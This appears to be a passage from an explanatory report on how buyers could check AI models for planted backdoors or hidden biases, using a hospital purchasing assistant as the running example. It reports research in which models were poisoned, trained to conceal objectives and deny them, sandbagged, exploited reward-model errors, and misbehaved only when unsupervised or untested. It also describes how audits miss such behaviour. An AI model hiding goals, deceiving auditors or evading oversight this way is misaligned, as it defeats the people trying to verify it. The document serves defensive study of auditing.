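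A common tool for signing models has been available since April 2025, when Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced it for the Open Source Security Foundation in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It works on models of any format or size, hashing every file and signing the list of hashes. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, it verifies a download by checking the signature, recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the signed ones. The user also enters the identity of the expected signer, because a valid signature alone doesn't show who made it. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a public log of signing events, which publishers can check for signatures that somebody else made in their name.

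These measures work well against someone who alters a file after its publisher has signed it, such as an intruder at a hosting site, but they don't protect against earlier tampering. Red Hat describes a verified model as exactly what its creators intended, which is reassuring only if the creators meant well and none of their staff interfered with the training.

A developer's signature also stops applying once someone else modifies the model. The volunteer who compressed the hospital's base model produced new files that the original developer's signature does not cover. The volunteer can sign those files only in their own name, and that signature would be just as valid if the files contained a backdoor.

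### What the maker says went in

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in one component and thousands of organisations need to know whether their software contains that component. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of fields for such lists for AI systems, with fifty fields in seven groups.

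Several fields would help the hospital. For each model, the bill should give a hash of the weights, the companies involved in pretraining or fine-tuning, and the earlier model it descends from. For each dataset, it should give a hash, the sources, and the methods of collecting, cleaning and labelling. It should also describe how any synthetic data was generated. With bills from everyone in the chain, the hospital would at least learn that the volunteer, the adapter's publisher and the contractor exist.

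The quality of a bill of materials depends on whoever fills it in. The author need not have made the component, and may enter "unknown" for a version number, or for a hash if they have no access to the file. A link to a model card is enough to describe the training method, and Laufer and colleagues found that some model cards are only a few characters long. The author can sign the bill, but a signature only proves who made the claims. The working group writes that a bill of materials is not sufficient and needs to be connected to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. A scanner looks for flaws that someone has already reported, so it won't find a new backdoor. Once someone has found a backdoor in a popular fine-tuned model, though, good bills would show within hours which products contain that model.

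The G7 list is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties under the European Union's AI Act, which bind companies once they take effect. Article 53, the part of the Act most relevant to model buyers, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but not from this one. However, the summary describes sources in broad terms, so nobody can search it for 250 unusual documents.

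Publishers of open-weight models usually disclose much less than a careful inspector would want. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) classifies a release as open-weight if it includes the weights, architecture and evaluation data but leaves out the training data, the training procedure and its settings. A few research groups publish nearly everything, including the makers of Pythia, the model in which Souly and colleagues planted their English-to-German switch. An inspector can trace a behaviour back to particular training examples with Pythia, but not with most of the models that people put into products.

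### Replaying the training

Even if the software firm hands over its 10,000 procurement conversations and they are clean, the hospital has only the firm's word that it trained the model on these conversations and no others. A proof-of-training scheme is meant to let the hospital check that claim.

The basic design comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They had other uses in mind, chiefly settling who owns a model and checking work that a company has farmed out to strangers' computers, but the method carries over. It relies on the fact that training is a long series of small steps, each of which anyone can repeat:

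*Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇Lᵢ₋₁*

Here *Wᵢ* is the full set of weights after step *i*, *∇Lᵢ₋₁* is the direction in which the error on the current batch of examples rises fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. A verifier who has the weights before a step, the batch and the settings can compute the weights that follow.

The trainer records the starting weights and then, as training proceeds, saves a copy of the weights every so often (a checkpoint) and notes which examples went into each batch. Afterwards the verifier receives this log and the data. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the listed steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log in compact form:

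*d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε for every i*

Applying the training procedure *g* to checkpoint *θᵢ* and data *xᵢ* must give a result within a distance *ε* of the next checkpoint. If the trainer added undeclared examples between two checkpoints, repeating the steps with only the declared data should give a result more than *ε* from the recorded checkpoint. The verifier must also check that the last checkpoint is the model on sale, which only requires comparing their hashes.

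Repeating every step takes as much computation as training did, so the verifier normally repeats only a sample. The trainer must not know in advance which parts the verifier will choose, or be able to rewrite the log after finding out. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to meet both conditions. The trainer builds a Merkle tree by hashing the checkpoints, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any checkpoint changes this final hash. The trainer publishes it in a public ledger. Both sides then select the segments to check using a random number that did not exist before publication, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. The trainer can then delete the other checkpoints, which saves a great deal of storage.

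How much a sample catches depends on how widely the trainer cheated. If a run has *M* segments, *m* of them contain undeclared data and the verifier repeats *k*, then

*chance of catching it ≈ 1 − (1 − m/M)ᵏ*

A verifier who checks 50 of 1,000 segments would almost certainly catch cheating if it affected 100 segments, but would catch it only about 40% of the time if it affected 10. A small fine-tuning run doesn't need sampling. Training on 10,000 conversations takes hours rather than months, so an independent laboratory could repeat the whole run.

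*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes a scheme in which an auditor repeats the full training run only if a client becomes suspicious. The auditor compares the final hash with the trainer's. If the hashes differ, the auditor and trainer work down their Merkle trees to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. Each comparison halves the range, so a log with a million checkpoints needs about twenty comparisons. A judge with ordinary computing resources can then repeat the disputed part of the training and decide whether the trainer or the auditor is wrong.

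Few companies would show their training data and methods to a customer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which deals with the same problem between governments, suggests giving the complete record to a data centre that both sides trust. The centre could re-run parts of the training to verify practically any property of it, including the data used. The hospital would receive a certificate instead of the data, and would have to trust the centre.

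### Computers that disagree about sums

Replay assumes that the same calculation gives the same answer twice. On the graphics processors (GPUs) that companies use for training, it often doesn't.

Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. Adding the last two first should give −65,503, but the format can only represent multiples of 32 around that size, so the computer rounds to −65,504 and the total is 0. Different GPUs add in different orders. On a slightly longer sum, one NVIDIA GPU returned 0 and another returned 0.0020. Over millions of steps, such differences can grow into visibly different weights, even with the same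 data, software and random seed.

The tolerance *ε* in the original scheme was meant to absorb these differences, but it also leaves room for forgery. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies whose fake logs passed the check, and they conclude that an auditor can't rely on comparing weights approximately.

Their remedy makes the two computers agree exactly. Both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and regularly round to 32 bits. Most disagreements affect only the digits that rounding removes. Occasionally a value falls so close to halfway between two 32-bit numbers that one machine would round up and the other down, so the trainer records the direction of rounding in these close cases and the auditor copies it. With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image network with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The method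 slows the arithmetic and requires a log of rounding decisions. Comparing stored weights at every step, as the older approach would require for a low error rate, would take over 140 times as much storage.

Badash and colleagues imitate the GPU in software, so the trainer's method doesn't have to change. They fed chosen numbers to three generations of NVIDIA hardware to work out the order in which each adds and where it rounds, then wrote a program that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. In their tests, the program's products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices matched the GPUs' in every digit. Matrix multiplication makes up most, but not all, of training, and ordinary processors do it far more slowly than GPUs, so the method suits spot checks better than repeating a whole run.

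Liu and Sharma avoid the problem by checking training steps on the same machine that has just performed them. Their system takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random 1% of updates during training. On a 2-billion-parameter language model, it lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. When they spread undeclared text evenly through a run, in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, the system detected it almost every time.

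Poisoned documents are easier to catch when they are spread across many training updates. If 250 of them fall into 250 different updates and each update has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance that at least one poisoned update is checked is 92%. If the trainer puts all 250 into a single update, the chance is 1%. Bunching them might not help the trainer much, because Souly and colleagues found that a model then needs more poisoned examples in total, but nobody seems to have worked out how the two effects balance. The system also depends on a checking program that runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code so that the trainer can't easily alter or imitate it, and they acknowledge that its resistance to forgery is an engineering assumption.

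Cryptography could in principle remove the need for such trust. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer produces a mathematical certificate that the declared calculation took place, and anyone can check it without seeing the data or repeating the work. But producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a moderate-sized network. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that takes under a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters, which is still tiny compared with language models. *OVIG* (2026) concludes that such proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models. It is also cautious about the main alternative, special hardware that certifies the software running on it, because attackers have bypassed the hardware's isolation. According to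 Srivastava and colleagues, a client loses every guarantee if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one GPU.

### Thompson's compiler

Even if all of this worked, and the hospital had proof that the firm's published conversations and code turned a particular base model into the purchasing assistant, the hospital would still need to find out whether the base model had a hidden bias or backdoor.

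Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic account of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson described a compiler with an added routine that inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program.

Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the routine, so Thompson added a second one, which made the compiler insert both routines whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the source. After that, a programmer could read every line of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, compile both, and still get a login program that accepted Thompson's password. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves.

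In machine learning, training data and training code correspond to source code, since people can read them, and the base model corresponds to the inherited compiler. The agents that Hu and colleagues built come close to Thompson's case, because clean fine-tuning made their backdoor usable, and replaying a log of that fine-tuning would have shown no discrepancy. Jia and colleagues allow for this problem by requiring that any weights taken from someone else have a valid proof of their own, and so on back to the random starting weights, which a dishonest trainer can also tamper with. For the hospital's assistant, the chain of proofs would be incomplete if any company declined to provide one.

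The comparison has limits. Thompson's routines copied themselves perfectly for as long as anyone used the compiler, whereas clean training often weakens a planted behaviour, as it did with the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues tested. Software is also easier to check. The security researcher David A. Wheeler later developed a test for Thompson's trick. An inspector compiles the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. This works because compilers can give the same output every time. Two honest attempts to train a base model on different equipment generally give different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering.

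### Reading the data

Reading the training data is still worthwhile when it is available. The software firm could read the contractor's conversations before training on them, which would take less work than looking for a backdoor afterwards. People can't read through much larger datasets, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and pretrained models it relies on. Another language model can read the data much faster than people can.

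Lamerton and Roger tried this on the data they had used to plant a loyalty to one politician. They drew 100 conversations at random from each of the three diluted mixtures described earlier and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. They then looked at the conversations with the top rating.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
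|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger report the results as 71%, 60% and 33%, and call data monitoring a primary line of defence. Data monitoring did succeed where their questioning of the finished models mostly failed. But the percentages come from a total of fifteen conversations. The 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 92% for the 71% result (5 out of 7) and about 6% to 79% for the 33% result (1 out of 3), so the apparent decline could be due to chance.

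If the decline is real, the monitor may have been no worse at its job in the last sample and simply had fewer poisoned conversations to find. Their expected number fell from about twelve in the first sample to about three in the last, and the monitor picked out between a third and a half of them each time. In each sample it also gave its top rating to exactly two clean conversations. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable at these proportions because a person can read seven conversations.

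False alarms would be a much bigger problem at the scale of pretraining. The two false alarms per sample amount to about 2% of clean text. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would be about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. At that rate, the monitor would flag about 3 million clean documents along with, at best, all 250 poisoned ones. A monitor for pretraining data would need a far lower false-alarm rate or a second round of checks on the flagged documents.

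The planted conversations were also unusually easy to recognise, because in them the assistant encouraged people to commit sabotage or political violence. A conversation that recommends Arden's gloves is not alarming by itself. An inspector would have to count outcomes by supplier over many conversations to see a suspicious pattern, such as an odd product code that turns up almost only where Arden wins. Some behaviours, such as the inductive backdoors described earlier, leave even less of this kind of evidence in the data.

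### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Training data is hardest to check by reading when the examples have no meaningful connection with the behaviour the model learns from them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

The researchers used a prompt to instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love owls. They had it produce long lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384", and threw away any output that departed from a strict format, so that no words could get through. They then took the original model without the instruction, fine-tuned it on the lists to make the "student", and asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

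According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. A student trained on numbers from the same model, when that model had not been told to favour anything, gave the same answer 12% of the time. The difference therefore came from the instruction to the teacher, which could affect the student only through the numbers.

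The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or solved math problems instead of listing numbers, and when the trait was more harmful than a fondness for owls. In one experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues kept only the math solutions that were correct and contained nothing objectionable. Students trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students trained on solutions from aligned teachers did not.

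The researchers searched for the signal themselves and could not reliably find it, even though they knew it was there. They read many examples by hand, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait from reading them. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

The transfer usually failed when the student came from a different base model than the teacher. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different OpenAI models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share an ancestor. The lists therefore seem to carry small statistical patterns particular to one network, which affect only a network with nearly the same weights. If the lists had contained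 a subtle reference to owls, other capable models should have been able to learn from it.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. If a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The core of the argument is short if the student minimises squared error. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount *δ*, and let *J* describe how the network's outputs on some input change when its weights change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jδ*. Training the student to close that gap changes its weights by

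*Δ ≈ η JᵀJδ*

and the component of this change in the teacher's direction is

*Δ · δ ≈ η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0*

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. The argument holds whatever the input is about. It fails if the two networks start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for many other reasons. This fits the experiments with unrelated models.

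The theorem explains a closely related case. It covers a single small training step, while real fine-tuning takes thousands, and it assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, while the owl-loving teacher had the student's weights and a different prompt. In a simpler demonstration, the researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a copy of its starting version to imitate it, using no pictures of digits and only outputs that did not stand for digits. The copy still learned to recognise digits.

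The traits in these experiments were simple, such as a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues say it remains unclear how the data carries these traits and whether more complex ones would pass in the same way. A secret loyalty is quite different from a preference for owls, but a mild preference for one supplier is similar.

The necessary conditions are also ordinary. Developers often generate fine-tuning data with a language model, and the contractor who sold the procurement conversations could easily have used the same popular base model as the software firm. If the contractor's copy favoured Arden, the conversations might pass on that bias even after the firm had deleted every mention of Arden, and the contractor might not know. Reading the conversations wouldn't help, but asking which model wrote them might, and the G7's list has a field for the answer. Using data from an unrelated model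 is not a dependable safeguard either, since *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect that crossed between model families and survived data filtering.

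## Testing the finished model from outside

A buyer who lacks a complete record of a model's training can still run the model and study its answers. The hospital needs only the text box that its purchasing staff already use. These black-box tests are inexpensive and work well on behaviour that shows up often. They work badly on behaviour that depends on a rare condition, mostly because the tests are unlikely to include that condition.

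### What a clean record of tests proves

Suppose the hospital puts *n* requests to the assistant, picked at random from its real purchasing work, and finds nothing wrong with the answers. If the assistant fails on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

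If the assistant answers 3,000 requests without a failure, the hospital can be fairly sure that it fails on fewer than one request in 1,000. For a hospital that places 50,000 orders a year, that could still mean up to 50 bad recommendations annually.

The limit holds only for requests that resemble the sample, and Arden's sales staff decide when the company's product code appears in requests. If none of the 3,000 contained the code, the hospital knows that it was rare during testing but not how the assistant responds to it.

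Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000⁴, or 10²⁰, possible triggers of four tokens. At a million tests a second, the search would take about three million years. A tester could pack 997 overlapping sequences into each prompt of 1,000 tokens, cutting the time to about 3,000 years if the trigger still works in the middle of nonsense. Freshly planted backdoors sometimes respond to near misses, as the one in Pythia did, which would shorten the search further. But a trigger can be longer than four tokens, or it can be a topic or situation with no fixed wording.

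A hidden bias with no trigger is a much easier target, because every relevant request gives some evidence of it. The tester writes pairs of offers, assigns the names of Arden and a rival to them at random, and counts how often the assistant picks Arden. An unbiased assistant will do so half the time, whatever else the offers contain. The number of trials depends on the size of the tilt and on the errors the tester will accept. Usual choices are a 5% chance of accusing a fair assistant (the significance level) and an 80% chance of catching a tilted one (the power). For a tilt from 50% to 52%:

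*n ≈ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.5)² / 0.02² = 4,900*

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the two error rates, 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single choice, and 0.02 is the tilt. Halving the tilt quadruples the number of trials needed. Detecting an assistant that picks Arden 55 times in 100 takes only about 780 trials by the same standard, or about 1,300 for a 95% chance of catching it.

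Once somebody thinks of testing Arden, a script can send 4,900 short requests in an afternoon. If the hospital has 200 suppliers and tests them all, it needs 980,000 trials, and about ten suppliers will look favoured by chance alone. It can retest those ten with new offers. This is practical, but it would miss a bias that applies only to, say, urgent orders from one department.

More elaborate statistical methods still need a suspected bias to test. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's answers with those of peer models. The method can confirm a suspected bias in a named subject area, but it doesn't identify biases that nobody suspected, and its result depends on the choice of peers.

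### Questions, unfinished answers and staged conversations

A tester with no particular suspicion can ask the model whether it favours any supplier, but someone who plants a preference can also train the model to deny it.

Other techniques depart from the usual chat format. In prefilling, the tester writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My hidden goal is to", and lets the model continue. The tester can also have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue outside any conversation. Training in concealment normally covers the assistant's replies in a chat and may not carry over to these formats. However, the hospital's text box allows only direct questions, and these techniques require an interface that accepts text outside the normal chat format, which the software firm may not offer.

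Automated auditing agents save the tester from writing every conversation by hand. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. The tester gives it seed instructions, each describing a situation or suspicion to explore. One language model, the auditor, plans a conversation with the target model and plays the user. It can write the target's standing instructions, invent tools and their results, prefill the target's answers, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Another language model, the judge, scores each transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

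The first release had 111 seeds. Anthropic tried them on 14 leading models and considered them too few to explore many unusual cases. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the tool, lists over 170 in its current documentation, *Inspect Petri*. These seeds cover general dangers such as deception and sabotage, so the hospital would have to write its own about suppliers.

Capable models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and they may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting and a set of more realistic seeds. Together they reduced such remarks by a median of 47% in Claude models. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real standing instructions, tools and code.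 Their measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The hospital could likewise test with old offers and the firm's actual instructions.

Realism matters even more for planted behaviour, because an attacker can make the absence of supervision the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their standing instructions indicated that nobody reviewed the answers. One of them, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers also trained five matching models that always behaved well. They then tried ten attacks, half using prefilled answers and half recasting the model as some other character, and collected 100 answers per model for each attack. The bad behaviour appeared about equally often in the tampered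 models and the clean ones. (The alternative they propose involves fine-tuning the suspect model, usually with access to its weights.)

Audits can also fail when nobody has planted anything. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. But in a later report on cybersecurity incidents, the company acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed, even though it had trained the models and had complete access to them.

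### Four teams and one hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden objective and other groups try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known example and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, March 2025).

The objective concerned reward models, which are separate models that imitate human judgement. Developers often refine a chatbot by having it produce many answers and reinforcing those that a reward model scores highly. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just 47 separate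 habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three also received a representative sample of its training data. After they had investigated freely, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

Auditors got many clues from talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked why, said the chocolate added depth of flavour. When auditors prefilled its answer with the start of a private note, it sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid mentioning reward models. But the three successful teams got the full answer by finding the few training documents that described the errors. In the best-performing team, a single researcher found them in 90 minutes with a tool for examining the model's internals.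 Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the data by meaning, using the same query, worked equally well.

The team without the data failed, but because there was only one such team, lack of skill or luck could also explain its failure. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, and warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. Still, like the team that failed, the hospital has no training data for its base model.

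The black-box techniques look even weaker against a model trained more thoroughly in concealment. In the original experiment, having the model write the user's messages revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a sentence about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. At those rates, a 95% chance of at least one revealing sample would require about 250 samples with the first technique or 25 with the second. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3. Both techniques worked at first, but almost entirely stopped working after the researchers trained the model to resist an automated interrogator, even though that training included neither technique.

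Another game tested whether auditors could recognise a model that hides its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box tests failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

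### Fifty-six models and an auditing agent

A game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and ran the game more than 11,000 times.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on fictional documents that described the model as having it. They then trained the models to conceal the behaviour. They trained some only to imitate denials, and trained others to imitate denials but also penalised them for admitting the behaviour. Using all four combinations of planting and concealment methods for each behaviour produced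 56 models.

The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran each set-up 16 times on each model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
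| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's messages or continuing plain text, with prompts by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, with the helper | 58.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits using its standard seeds | 30.9% |

Five other tools looked inside the model, and none did as well as the three with a helper.

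The agent usually found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery, by chatting with the model. Behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions were harder to find, but the right tool could reveal the condition. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When it had the model write users' messages in bulk, many of the imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic staff, because the training conversations had contained such users. The agent then compared the model's feedback to staff of different companies. When the model had been trained to conceal the behaviour only by imitating denials, the agent found the favouritism with this tool in 14 of 16 runs on the model trained on demonstrations and in 15 of 16 on the one trained on documents.

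The training method mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all set-ups, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then to imitate denials, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and then penalised for admissions. On the latter models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

The difference between training on documents and training on demonstrations probably comes from what the models can describe. Before any concealment training, every model trained on documents often described its behaviour when questioned, while most of those trained on demonstrations did not. A model that has learned from examples to favour Arden may be unable to describe that preference, in which case it isn't lying when it denies having one. An attacker who plants a behaviour through example conversations, the most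 natural method for a contractor selling training data, would therefore get some concealment without training the model to conceal anything.

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined why useful tools often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue plain text, it never did. Tools could also distract it. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it otherwise would, and it often asked about ideas from Petri's seeds, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. The agent also sometimes misinterpreted the evidence. One model became increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

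These are partly weaknesses of a small model from 2025, and the researchers expect more capable agents to need less help. But the scoring is generous in allowing ten guesses, because a buyer would have to follow up all ten. Every model in the set also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

While checking transcripts, the researchers also found an unintended flaw in some of their own models, which kept writing past the end of their answers and made up the user's next message. About 11% of the examples in one training set had contained a user's message where an answer belonged. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. A general search could find the flaw because it appeared in a fifth of the transcripts they sampled.

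Reading a model's written reasoning can help too, if the supplier shows it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and compared how easily a black-box auditor found them. The auditor tended to succeed more often when the models mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning (correlation 0.79). If a bias never appears in the reasoning, the tester has to look for a pattern by counting the model's choices.

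In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found a way for auditors to use the effect that passed a preference for owls between models through lists of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of Llama on AuditBench models' answers to everyday questions, then questioned the copy. When told to answer directly, the copies described the hidden behaviour in 65% of answers on average at the most revealing point of their training, compared with 22% for the original models. Copies of a clean model mostly did not invent such behaviours, although for two of the 14 behaviours they did so 16.5% of the time.

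The method seems to work because the copy picks up the behaviour more readily than the habit of denying it. It works better if the auditor can see the suspect model's next-token probabilities, since copies trained on the text alone generally admitted less. The copy should preferably start from the same base model as the suspect. The method helped much less with models whose training had penalised admissions. Prasanna and colleagues left out the models trained on demonstrations because those may not be able to describe their own behaviour, and they think the same may be true of models with backdoors.

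### How much an auditor must already know

Lamerton and Roger audited their own models, the ones loyal to a politician, and varied what the auditor knew in advance. At each of five levels of knowledge, they used five static techniques, meaning fixed prompts that don't adapt to the model's answers. These were direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled private notes, continuing plain text, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times, for 30 results per technique at each level for each model. They checked by hand everything an AI judge flagged as revealing the loyalty.

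| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any one technique and model size | All five techniques together, by model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% | 3–6% |
| 5 | The principal, the condition and the behaviour | 33% | 5–17% |

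Knowing the condition without the politician's name did not help. The 17% at level 4 is five answers out of 30, with a 95% interval of 7% to 34%, which is probably too narrow because the 30 answers came from only ten prompts. On models trained on diluted data, no technique exceeded about 3% at level 4. By contrast, the monitor that checked samples of the training data found planted examples in every mixture without being given the politician's name.

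The true detection rate could still be above zero. By the 3/*n* rule, zero detections in 30 answers is compatible with a rate as high as 10%, and zero in the 150 answers from all five techniques is compatible with a rate as high as 2%. An auditor could compensate for a low rate by asking more questions. If one answer in 100 revealed the loyalty, a set of 300 answers would include at least one that did about 95% of the time.

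Recognising the real loyalty would be harder, because models under this kind of questioning often invent secret objectives that nobody gave them. Even with a full description of the real loyalty, the AI judge raised false alarms on 35 of the 106 answers it flagged across the experiment. Lamerton and Roger could identify these errors because they knew what the real loyalty was. An auditor at level 1 could not tell from the answers which of the alleged loyalties, if any, was real.

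Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 Petri audits on each model at each level. At levels 1 to 3, the loyal behaviour never appeared. At level 5 they told the auditor to play frustrated supporters of the politician, and the behaviour appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of audits on the small, medium and large models. But the small model had produced similar answers in 70% of audits before anyone tampered with it, because it responded badly to extreme requests. So even an auditor who knows everything needs a baseline for comparison. For the medium model, they repeated the audits with four other politicians' names. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores, which is better evidence of loyalty than the 50% figure alone.

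Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples were small and that the loyalty was weaker outside their own test conversations. In the models trained on diluted data, it appeared in at most 15% of Petri audits, even at level 5. Some audits may therefore have missed the loyalty because it worked poorly, and a behaviour that an auditor's conversations seldom trigger might seldom affect real users either. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could make the loyalty more reliable. A more reliable loyalty would be more dangerous, but also easier to confirm for an auditor who had guessed the right principal and condition.

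They suggest searching for that combination systematically by running audits for every plausible pair and comparing the rates. Suppose the hospital lists 200 suppliers that might be the principal and 50 conditions that might activate the loyalty, such as an urgent order, a certain department or a price just above a rival's. With 20 audits for each pair, it needs

*200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 audits*

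Whether a brute-force search of this kind is affordable depends on who is paying, though Lamerton and Roger call it computationally prohibitive. If each audit cost 50 cents, the search would cost $100,000, which is too much for one hospital's purchasing department but not for a large software company that sells to many hospitals.

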